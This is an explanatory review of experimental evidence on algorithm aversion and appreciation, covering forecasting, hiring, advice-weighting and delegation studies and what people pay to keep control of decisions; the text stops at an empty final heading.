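# Do people prefer human authority over better machine decisions? The empirical evidence

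## What the question is and how a study could answer it

Algorithm aversion is choosing a human's judgment over a machine's even though the machine performs as well or better. "Machine" here means any algorithm, statistical model or AI system that makes or recommends a decision. The term spread after *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts often chose a human forecaster, even when they had seen the model do better. Other researchers have found the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice because it comes from a machine. If people resist machines only because they doubt the results, a better machine with a proven record should win them over, but a good record will not be enough if they value self-determination, that is, deciding their own affairs whether or not others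 would decide better.

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt had 1,919 US job seekers each make eight choices between hiring systems with randomly assigned features. A choice might be between a system in which an AI decides and wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants, and one in which a human decides after an AI makes a suggestion and about 30% are wrongly rejected. The second system also explains its decisions, but the two are otherwise the same. Giving a human the final decision raised the chance that an applicant picked a system by 27.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 28.5 points from cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Many applicants must have accepted extra wrongful rejections to have a human decide, since the error rate would have counted for far more if everyone had put accuracy first.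 Their exact share can't be worked out from these averages.

### Four explanations

The applicant may doubt the machine's results. They may not believe the accuracy figure they are shown, or they may believe it but think it doesn't apply to their own case. According to this performance explanation, resistance disappears once people see and accept that the machine is better. *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) discusses experiments on medical AI by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, who linked patients' resistance to a fear that a machine would neglect what was unique about them. A patient with that fear can accept that the machine diagnoses most people better and still want a doctor. So resistance that persists after people read an accuracy rate may still come from doubt about results.

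Another worry is who controls the machine and who answers for it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, divide this into three questions: whether people can understand a decision, whether they can challenge it, and whether a government that has handed a task to a machine can take it back. A higher success rate addresses none of these, but safeguards should, and Wang and colleagues tested some. A right to human review after a rejection raised the chance that applicants picked a system by 15.6 percentage points, and an independent bias audit raised it by 6.8. The right to review had about the same effect whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants, with any difference inside the 5 points that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. If applicants wanted a review only to undo mistakes, they should have valued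 it more where mistakes were three times as common, so this result suggests that they also value safeguards for other reasons. The evidence is not decisive, because applicants were told that a review was available but not how often reviews corrected mistakes, and because the value of human involvement, the feature that mattered most to them, did not stay within the same margin.

Some people may dislike machines deciding, whatever the results and whatever the safeguards. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, sets out a way to tell this dislike from doubt. In her model an evaluator judges a piece of work after learning whether a human or a machine produced it, and after seeing an imperfect signal of its quality. The evaluator approves the work when

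E[q | s, g] ≥ c_g

where q is the quality, s the signal, g the source (human or machine), and c_g a cost that the evaluator feels in approving work from that source. Doubt about results lowers the left side. Expected quality is an average of the signal and of what the evaluator believed about the source beforehand, weighted by how precise each is. Suppose the evaluator expects 4 out of 10 from machines and 6 from humans, and the signal shows 6. If belief and signal weigh the same, the machine's work rates 5 and the human's 6. If the signal weighs nine times as much, the ratings are 5.8 and 6, and the gap has almost closed. Dislike sits on the right side, as a higher c for machines, and better information leaves it where it was. When Antoniou ran an experiment, in which participants judged answers to economic questions that came with a label naming human economists or AI chatbots as the source,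 they did not systematically favor the human answers. There was no aversion for the model to explain, so its main prediction still awaits a test.

The remaining explanation is that people value self-determination. If so, they resist the machine for the same reason they would resist another person who offered to decide for them. A study can test this by having another person make that offer.

| Explanation | If the machine proves better | If it comes with safeguards | If another human decides instead |
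|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about results | Resistance disappears | It falls only so far as safeguards catch errors | Acceptable if people think the human more accurate |
| Doubt about control | Resistance remains | It disappears | Acceptable if the human answers for the decision |
| Dislike of machines as such | Resistance remains | It remains | Acceptable |
| Self-determination | Resistance remains | It remains | People resist the human too |

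A single sample can include all of these kinds of people. *In Praise of Computation* reports that a tested population split about evenly between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. After learning something about the algorithm, many people moved toward it and many did not. Those who moved fit the explanation that people doubt the algorithm's results. Those who did not could belong in any other row of the table, or they could have read the information without believing it.

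### Agency as one reason among many

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) collects twelve drivers of algorithm aversion from the research literature, including a wish for agency. About half of the others reflect doubt about results. People do not understand why a machine performs well, think the task too subjective for it, have great confidence in a particular doctor, or believe that the machine leaves out something relevant. They forgive a human error more readily than the same error by a machine. Experienced workers may be sure that they know things the machine does not, and may have a motive for being sure. Habit, aversion to forecasts of loss, the example of colleagues, and unease with new technology have little to do with the merits of either decider. A moral sense that a human ought to decide about bail or asylum comes nearest to dislike of machines as such,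 though "dislike" may be too dismissive a word.

People may want agency for several reasons. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, they may value choosing for its own sake, assume they know best what is good for them, want the responsibility, or want to learn by making mistakes. Assuming that one knows best amounts to doubting the machine's results, and wanting to learn is a reason to choose badly now in order to choose better later.

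Economists distinguish two kinds of value in having control. Its instrumental value comes from the better results a person gets by deciding for themselves, and its intrinsic value is any value it has apart from its effect on results. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 6 to someone, and a delegate would pick either with equal chance. Delegation is then worth 8 on average, choosing is worth 10, and the instrumental value of choosing is 2. If the person pays 3 to keep the choice, the extra 1 is intrinsic. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose*, isolate the intrinsic part by building, for each participant, a pair of options that the participant finds equally good, so a participant who pays to choose between them cannot be paying for a better result. They also note that this payment may reflect either pleasure in deciding or displeasure at having someone else decide, and that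 the two look identical in the data.

### Three kinds of control

"Human control" can mean deciding for oneself, being judged by a human rather than a machine, or a people governing itself. A finding about one of these does not carry over to the others.

Delegation games in the laboratory, like the one Freundt and her co-authors ran, address the first kind, because participants can keep a decision about their own money or hand it over. Surveys about everyday tasks address it less directly. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents for 45 uses, including booking travel, managing money and helping with emotional distress. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, and people who feared losing the fulfillment of doing the task themselves wanted less. These are correlations between questionnaire answers,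 but they suggest that doubt and something closer to an intrinsic value of control are both present.

The hiring choice differs because the applicant decides nothing under either system; the employer's machine or human does. A preference for the human therefore cannot be a wish to decide for oneself. It may be a wish for recognition from another person, which Wang and colleagues call relational standing, or a belief that only a human will weigh individual circumstances. The same ambiguity appears in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), in which 777 Americans each rated human and automated decisions in one of four areas: health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants rated human decisions as more acceptable in three of the four areas, and praised human judgment and its grasp of context. The ratings don't show whether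 they expected this grasp of context to make decisions more accurate or thought that people deserve to have their context heard even if accuracy suffers.

When a people governs itself, no single citizen decides, so self-government depends on whether the public can instruct, question and remove whoever does. Wuttke and colleagues study this through British citizens' sense of control when the state uses AI in tax, welfare and bail. People who value self-government should object to a human official whom nobody can remove as much as to a machine, so they should accept some human decision-makers and not others. An experiment will also struggle to separate doubts about control from the value of self-determination, because a public that can challenge and reverse a machine's decisions has kept much of its self-government.

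### What a telling comparison needs

A study that offers only two deciders cannot separate the main explanations. If participants choose between themselves and a machine, those who keep the decision may dislike machines or may like deciding. If they choose between another human and a machine, the study cannot detect a wish to decide for oneself. Sunstein and Gaffe likewise note that the agency explanation assumes a choice between oneself and an algorithm. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore in which people relied more on advice that the researchers attributed to an algorithm than on advice attributed to a person. In one of them, with 403 participants, that preference weakened when the alternative to the algorithm was the participant's own estimate rather than an outside adviser's.

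A study can distinguish a wish to decide from a dislike of machines by letting people keep a decision, hand it to another person, or hand it to a machine. If they are about equally unwilling to delegate to the person and the machine, that shows a wish to decide. If they will delegate to the person but not to an equally good machine, that points to a dislike of machines. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports laboratory experiments with this design, in which the same participants said how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent.

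The performance of both the human and the machine must also be known, and the machine's must be better. Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish cases where the machine outperforms people, cases where nobody knows which is better, and cases where people outperform the machine. Writers have applied the label "algorithm aversion" to all three, but only in the first does preferring a human mean accepting worse performance. Studies that hold accuracy equal leave open whether people would accept a more accurate machine. In a hypothetical example from Pezzo and Beckstead, patients might prefer a human to a machine when both are right 80% of the time, or when both are right 90% of the time, yet choose a 90% machine over an 80% human. In some of the medical experiments they discuss, patients did accept an AI that was better than the human provider. Yet of more than 25 articles that had cited this work, they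 knew of none that mentioned that the resistance held only at equal accuracy, and a few cited it as proof of resistance to a more accurate machine. They add that the 2015 forecasting paper has been misreported in the same way, since participants who had not seen the model err preferred it to their own judgment and to other people's.

Participants need to know their own performance too. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether someone kept control of a decision out of overconfidence or on principle.

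The last requirement is real stakes, because people's stated preferences (what they say they want) can differ from their revealed preferences (what they choose when the choice has consequences for them). *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gives the examples of physicians, whose preferred treatments may differ from the ones they prescribe, and of house buyers who want large lots and buy smaller ones. Sunstein and Gaffe report emerging evidence that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgments than when they answer hypothetical questions. This is a reason for caution about the hiring result, since none of those applicants lost a job by preferring the human. Where money is at stake, researchers can measure the control premium, the expected gain that a person gives up to keep a decision.

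Real stakes do not show why people choose as they do, however, because someone who pays to keep control of a decision may just expect to decide better. Freundt and colleagues argue that neither surveys nor observational data can identify the intrinsic value of choice, because almost any choice, or any question about how much choosing matters, makes people think of its practical benefits. The stakes are also limited, since experimenters can let people lose a few dollars to keep control but cannot let them serve a longer prison sentence. The evidence on parole and on government by machine will therefore rely largely on what people say.

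### From what people want to what they are owed

Even if a well-designed study found a large intrinsic value of control, it would not show that people have a claim to decide, or to have a human decide about them. People's preferences vary too much to be the basis for such a claim. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that an intrinsic preference for making one's own choice was widespread in nine countries, with stark differences between them. In the experiment by Freundt and colleagues, 27.1% of participants would pay to have someone else choose. If entitlement followed preference, people in some countries would be owed less freedom than people in others, and those participants would be owed none. John Stuart Mill's case for liberty as an element of well-being, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that freedom to choose is part of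 a good life, do not depend on how many people want to choose.

A majority may want human judges to decide on bail, but Sunstein and Gaffe warn that if a machine would decide better, granting that wish may lead to more crime, more imprisonment, or both, and much of the harm falls on people whom nobody asked. They still think it reasonable for people to accept more mistakes in order to take responsibility for their own lives. Wang and colleagues conclude from their hiring experiment that better performance does not substitute for a right that applicants can invoke. Their data support this as a claim about what applicants would accept. Whether applicants should have the right is a moral and legal question, and the relevant considerations include the size of the preference and the qualified people whom the human wrongly turns away.

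## Forecasting experiments: rejecting a model after seeing it err

The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name were about forecasting, where researchers can check predictions against outcomes and pay people for accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five of them. In the first, 361 people in a laboratory at the Wharton business school played the part of an admissions officer. They read the applications of real former MBA students, including test scores, interview quality and work experience. They then forecast each student's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career success two years later. Participants knew that a statistical model, built from the records of hundreds of past students, made the same forecasts from the same information.

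The experiment began with 15 unpaid practice forecasts. One group made their own and learned after each how the student had done. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the actual results, and a third made their own forecasts and saw the model's as well. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then moved on to ten forecasts that paid $1 each if they came within 5 percentiles of the actual result. Before starting, participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten.

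| What participants saw in practice | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Their own forecasts and the results | 57 of 90 | 63% |
| The model's forecasts and the results | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both sets of forecasts and the results | 21 of 90 | 23% |

The counts come from *An example data analysis*, in which Collins reran the analysis on the original data. Most people who had never seen the model forecast bet on it, and seeing their own errors in practice did not change that. Among people who had watched the model err, only about a quarter bet on it. In the paid round, the model missed by 22.1 percentiles on average and the participants by 26.6. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, and the participants' own $1.38. Across the five experiments, 82% of the people who saw both forecasters (610 of 741) saw the model do better during practice,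 yet they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

A margin of four or five percentiles might reasonably have seemed close to participants, so two further experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people online, used a task where the model was far ahead. Participants forecast where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, but the effect was weaker. In the larger experiment, participants who had seen the model beat them were reliably less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform, but in the smaller one this difference was not reliable (p = 0.11).

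### Why the machine's errors counted for more

Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched it forecast. People who had seen only their own results had made larger errors than the model, but their confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, watching the model reliably lowered confidence in it. Watching the human forecaster reliably lowered confidence in the human in only one of them. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a human who makes the same mistake.

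High expectations of the model may explain part of this. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get about 17. In fact, the model got 6 right and people got 2. People who had watched the model expected it to get 15, and people who had practiced expected to get 8 themselves. Both expectations had roughly halved, but this was a drop of about 15 states for the model and only 9 for people. Someone who expects near perfection learns more from an error than someone who expects many errors, so people could react more strongly to the model's errors without being biased against machines.

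Beliefs about accuracy did not fully explain some participants' choices, though. People who had watched the model still expected 15 exact answers from it and 9 from themselves. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Across all five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. A dislike of machines or a wish to decide would show up in such ties. Dietvorst and colleagues also allow that a five-point rating may not capture all of people's disdain for a model they have seen err.

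In one experiment, 354 new participants each replayed the practice round of someone from the first experiment, then bet either on that person or on the model. Neither option let participants forecast for themselves, yet the share who chose the model was again lower among those who had seen it err. The effect of visible errors therefore does not depend on a wish to decide for oneself. Participants were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than the earlier participants had been to bet on it over themselves. That comparison is between two separate experiments, and overconfidence would explain the difference as well as a wish to decide would.

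The participants' other answers mostly suggest doubt about results. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and humans were better at learning from mistakes, improving with practice and spotting underrated candidates. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo, in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), suggests how such beliefs could make a machine's error look worse. If a machine follows a fixed rule, an error is evidence that the rule is bad, whereas a person who errs may do better next time. She adds that people may believe they have extra information, such as a sense of who chooses which degree, and that a systematic preference for humans need not be an aversion to anything.

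The hope that people's forecasts would improve was misplaced in this task. In the admissions experiment, people missed by 26.7 percentiles in practice (among those who saw both forecasters) and by 26.6 in the paid round (among everyone). People also became more confident in themselves for a poor reason, an easier target. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts than people with much stricter targets (3.20 against 2.67) and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model was about the same.

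Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that offers a different explanation, also based on results. Human forecasters' performance varies more than machines', and people may accept a higher chance of very bad forecasts in exchange for a higher chance of very good ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 ratings, in which every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. The explanation may fit better when the outcome is highly uncertain, which is where Dietvorst and Bharti found the strongest preference for variable performance.

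### A small power to adjust

If people reject a machine because they expect it to err, they may accept it once they can correct it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this by having participants forecast the percentiles of 20 high school seniors on a standardized math test. This time participants read that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, rather than watching it err. One group then chose between using only the model's forecasts and using only their own. Another group had the same choice but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20 completely. In the laboratory version, participants could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

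An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues includes the same comparison for the airline task. A third experiment varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts.

| Experiment | No adjustment | Limited adjustment of every forecast | Overruling 10 of 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math scores, 288 people in a laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
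| Math scores, 816 people online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | Not tested |

The percentages are the shares of participants who chose the model. The bottom row is the most informative because cutting the permitted adjustment from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference.

A last experiment, with 818 people online, tested whether the effect survives experience. In the first round, some participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, and others could adjust them. Everyone then learned how large the errors had been and chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without adjustment, compared with 12% of those who had not. In the earlier draft, only the people who had to use the model unchanged became less satisfied after seeing their results, although their results were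 at least as good as anyone's. The difference between the groups may partly arise because people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own, so nothing in the first round showed them how badly they would have done.

Limiting adjustments also kept errors down. In the second round, people who could move the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). People who could change its forecasts freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Participants had picked these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

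### A wish for some say, or a wish to correct errors

Dietvorst and colleagues expected adjustment to help because it would let people fix the errors they foresaw. A person with that motive should value being able to make large adjustments more than being limited to small ones. The online math experiment paid 50 cents for an average error within 5 percentiles and 10 cents less for each further 5. Leaving the model alone, with its typical error of 17.5, would earn 20 cents. Moving every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut the error to 15.5 at best, which still earns 20 cents, while moving every forecast 10 percentiles in the right direction could cut it to 7.5 and earn 40 cents. Yet almost the same share of people chose the model whether they could adjust it by 2 percentiles or by 10.

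The size of participants' adjustments supports the same conclusion. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average. If people had wanted corrections of about that size, those limited to 2 percentiles should have used the full 2 nearly every time, but they averaged only 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that participants wanted some control over the outcome but did not particularly want more of it.

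The results do not rule out a wish to correct errors, because each participant saw only one limit and had nothing to compare it with. Someone who has never done the task may not realize how little a change of 2 percentiles can fix, and may see the offer simply as permission to correct mistakes. Showing each participant several limits, or letting them buy a wider one, would separate the two motives better. The range of limits was also narrow, and Dietvorst and colleagues note that a limit of 1 percentile might have attracted fewer people and a limit of 20 more.

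In these experiments, people's reluctance to use a model's forecasts had little to do with its being a machine. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, researchers offered some participants a model's forecasts and others an earlier participant's forecasts, and described both as off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants could not adjust the forecasts, 46% of those offered the model's forecasts used them, compared with 21% of those offered the person's. When they could adjust each forecast by 5 percentiles, the shares rose to 69% and 41%, an increase in the odds of acceptance by a factor of about 2.6 in both cases. People were more reluctant to rely on another person than on an equally accurate machine, the opposite of what a dislike of machines would produce. Many preferred their own forecasts, but they did not know how accurate those would be, so the preference could reflect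 either overconfidence or a desire to decide for themselves.

If participants wanted to decide for themselves, a token amount of control was enough to satisfy them. A person who may shift a forecast by only 2 percentiles when the typical error is 17.5 decides almost nothing, and someone who cared about running their own affairs should have noticed. So when a machine recommends and a person approves or can overrule, people's willingness to accept the arrangement is weak evidence that the person in it has real power. Dietvorst and colleagues advise managers that employees may accept being tied closely to a model as long as they can change its forecasts slightly. An organization could use the same finding to win consent by offering a control that changes very little.

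### When people prefer a machine's advice

The control group in the first experiment had mostly chosen the model, and in Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, that preference is the main finding. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice, a quantity called weight of advice:

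weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice, and then gave a final answer. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound from the truth, but some people thought that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other participants. Each person's reliance on the advice was scored from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. The average was 0.45 for people who thought that the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 for the others. For someone who first guessed 143 pounds, those scores correspond to final answers of 152 and 149. Since both groups received the same number, only the label could have caused the difference.

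The pattern held for forecasts of a song's place on the Billboard chart (0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for people), and even for guesses about how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, many of them specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict the attraction result, and the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice. When 52 participants could pick their adviser, 39 chose the algorithm over another participant.

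These results are compatible with the admissions experiment, because nobody in the experiments by Logg and colleagues saw the algorithm err before deciding how much to trust it. They argue that this is common, since forecasts about finance or politics may take years to check. They also cite earlier work by Dijkstra on logic problems, in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it make mistakes.

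Weight of advice measures a weaker form of reliance than handing over a decision. The participant gives the final answer and can ignore the adviser without penalty, so someone who cares a great deal about deciding can still score high. How to interpret a score also depends on the benchmark. In an additional experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's from an average of 314 people. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved about halfway toward the person's estimate and nearly all the way toward the algorithm's. They moved about a quarter of the way toward the person's and a third of the way toward the algorithm's. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell much further short of the most accurate weight for the algorithm.

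The preference for algorithmic advice disappeared among experts. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by mid-2017, to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The public gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from the algorithm. Since the professionals also discounted human advice, their resistance looks like confidence in their own judgment.

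Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, without a practice round, and asked participants whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the choice was between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the choice was between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in the algorithm was nearly identical in the two groups (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), but people rated their confidence in their own estimate at 2.86 and in another participant's at 2.53. Fewer people chose the algorithm over themselves because they trusted their own estimate more than a stranger's, and Logg and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfidence.

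Overconfidence may not be the only reason a third of the participants facing that choice kept their own estimate, since on average participants still rated the algorithm well above themselves. Some of that third no doubt thought they were more accurate. Others may have been willing to earn less in order to rely on their own judgment, but a single choice between two estimates cannot show how many.

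## What people pay to keep a decision from another person

Economists have measured how much people will give up to rely on themselves, mostly in experiments where the alternative is another person rather than a machine. A dislike of machines can't explain a refusal to delegate in these experiments, but people may also refuse because they expect the delegate to do worse, want to avoid risk, or care how much the delegate earns. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate the value of deciding from all of these motives. The 2013 working paper of the same name describes the procedure and results.

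### Putting a price on the right to decide

The experiment, at the University of Zurich, paired a principal with an agent. The principal began with the right to decide and could delegate it to the agent. Whoever held the right chose between two versions of a project and picked an effort level from 0 to 100, which set the percentage chance of success. In most games, one version paid the principal more and the other paid the agent more. The decision-maker also paid for the effort, at a cost that rose with its square, so an effort of 60 cost 36 points. In one game, a success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under the agent's, while a failure paid her 100. Every 100 points were worth 6 Swiss francs.

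The principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate the decision, without knowing what effort the agent had chosen. If the agent's effort met her minimum, the agent's choices took effect, and otherwise hers did. Her best strategy was to state her true minimum, because a higher one could leave her with a decision she would rather have delegated, and a lower one could delegate it on terms she disliked. Her minimum therefore marked the point where she valued keeping and delegating the decision equally, whatever she guessed about the agent.

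At that point each option amounts to a lottery with known prizes and known chances. The control lottery is what she faces if she decides, and the delegation lottery is what she faces if an agent decides with exactly the minimum effort. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers showed her both lotteries from each of the ten games she had played, in mixed order, without mentioning agents or telling her that the lotteries came from her own choices. For each lottery she stated her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of playing it. A computer then drew a sure payment at random. She received that payment if it was at least as high as her stated figure and played the lottery otherwise, so she again did best by answering honestly.

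In the game the two options were equally good to her, and only one of them let her decide. This gives the formula

value of the control lottery + intrinsic value of deciding = value of the delegation lottery

where both lottery values are certainty equivalents. If deciding is worth nothing in itself, the two certainty equivalents should match. If the delegation lottery is worth more, the principal must have demanded extra money to give up the decision.

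Suppose a principal in the game described above would choose an effort of 60 if she kept the decision. After paying for the effort, she would face a control lottery with a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, which averages 136. If she cared only about average earnings, she would delegate to any agent whose effort was at least 40, because a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100 also averages 136. Suppose she instead delegates only if the agent's effort is at least 60. At that minimum, the delegation lottery has a 60% chance of 190 points and a 40% chance of 100, which averages 154. Later, with no agent involved, she says she would accept a sure 120 points in place of the control lottery and 140 in place of the delegation lottery. The intrinsic value of deciding is then 140 − 120 = 20 points, or 1.20 francs. If she had given the same figure for both, her high minimum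 would have reflected only her attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings.

### How large the value was, and when it grew

On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the matching control lotteries. Deciding had a positive value for 83% of them and a negative value for 16%, and its average value was positive in all ten games. Using average payoffs instead of certainty equivalents gives a gap of 7.1%, which is closer to a control premium in the strict sense. The two measures probably differ because the control lotteries were usually riskier. In the invented example, the prizes run from 64 to 184 points if the principal decides and from 100 to 190 if the agent does, so a cautious person would value the control lottery less, relative to the delegation lottery, than the average payoffs suggest.

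Five of the games repeated the other five with every payoff and cost doubled, and the intrinsic value of deciding roughly doubled too. If it had been a fixed sum, it would have mattered little in larger decisions.

The games also differed in how far the two players' interests conflicted. In one, the project's two versions paid the principal 220 or 160 points, so it mattered a good deal to her who chose, while in another they paid her the same. The intrinsic value of the decision was lowest in the games with the greatest conflict. Bartling and colleagues had expected the opposite, because some political scientists regard power as the ability to prevail over someone who wants something else. Conflict does make a decision more useful to hold, but that is instrumental value, which the method removes. The researchers suggest that people take less pleasure in a decision that goes against someone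 else's interests, though they did not test this.

The experimenters also tested other explanations for why principals valued the right to decide. Principals might have been unwilling to give up the right because they already had it, but those who were more loss-averse in a separate task did not value it more. They might also have believed that being involved would bring them luck, but 91% would pay nothing to personally roll the dice that determined their payoffs. However, every principal started with the right to decide, so the experiment does not show what people would pay to obtain a decision that belongs to someone else.

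### Betting on oneself

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) uses a simpler experiment that accounts for overconfidence, the reason Logg and colleagues gave for people's reliance on their own estimates. Participants previewed questions from a quiz they would take and from another that an anonymous partner would take. They estimated the chance that they, or the partner, would answer each question correctly. They then chose between a bet that paid $20 if they got a particular question right and one that paid $20 if the partner got a different question right. If they had always followed their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of expected earnings.

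The estimate is a range because the bets don't show exactly how much each person would give up to rely on themselves, as Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) explain in a working paper with slightly different shares (59.9% against 56.3%). Someone who bets on themselves when the two chances are equal, but on the partner when the partner is 20 percentage points ahead, would give up somewhere between 0 and 20 points of probability. The average premium is $0.62 per bet if the researchers count such a person as giving up nothing, and $1.19 if they use the midpoint. Participants earned about $8 per bet on average.

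Most of the effect came from choices where participants' two estimates were close. When the estimates were within 10 percentage points, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% their estimates implied. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. If people treat machines the same way, a premium of this size would lead them to keep a decision from a slightly better machine, but rarely from a far better one.

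Participants could judge their own ability more easily than a stranger's, so they may have been avoiding uncertainty about the partner. To test this, the researchers showed one group the partner's own estimates. Another group also saw the partner's score on an earlier quiz and the share of previous participants who had answered the question correctly. The average premium per person did not fall as people learned more. When the researchers pooled all the bets, though, the effect nearly vanished in the best-informed group, because a few of its members repeatedly bet on the partner against their own estimates. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment does not rule out that participants were avoiding uncertainty.

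The partner in this experiment answers a quiz question, and the participant's pay depends on the answer, but the partner makes no decisions for the participant. Participants paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance, which is close to self-determination but not the same as making a choice.

### Paying while knowing the cost

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) asked whether people know that control is costing them money. They analyzed data from 50 people who repeatedly chose between two colored shapes, one of which led to the better outcome. In some rounds a right choice won £10, and in others a wrong choice lost £10. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 practice rounds, participants could pay a delegate, which they knew was an algorithm, to choose for them. They saw its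 success rate and fee each time.

Delegating was the better option in half of the rounds, but people delegated in only about 29%. They kept the decision nearly half the time when delegating would have paid more, but delegated only about 5% of the time when keeping it would have paid more. They slightly overrated their own accuracy, estimating it at 56.7% on average. After correcting for each person's estimate, the researchers calculated the control premium, which is the extra amount an algorithm would have had to offer before a person was equally likely to delegate or not. It was £2.50 in rounds with gains and £3.53 in rounds with losses. Participants lost less than this through poor delegation decisions, about £0.70 a round, because many of the algorithms on offer were not worth using.

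The participants also estimated how often they had made the right choice about delegating. On average, their estimates matched their record, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knowingly paid for control. The estimates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because someone can know that they chose wrongly about a quarter of the time without knowing that nearly all of the mistakes came from delegating too little. Each person's estimate also correlated only modestly with their record, at 0.38 in the rounds with losses and 0.27 in the rounds with gains.

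The correction for overconfidence is also incomplete. Participants estimated their accuracy only once, at the end, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. A person who expected to be right 57% of the time overall could still have felt sure about a particular pair. Some of the premium could come from a dislike of paying fees, or from a dislike of algorithms, since the experiment had no human adviser. The experiment shows that people delegate too little to a machine in a task where they have no skill, but it does not show that a wish to decide is the only cause.

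### What exactly people value

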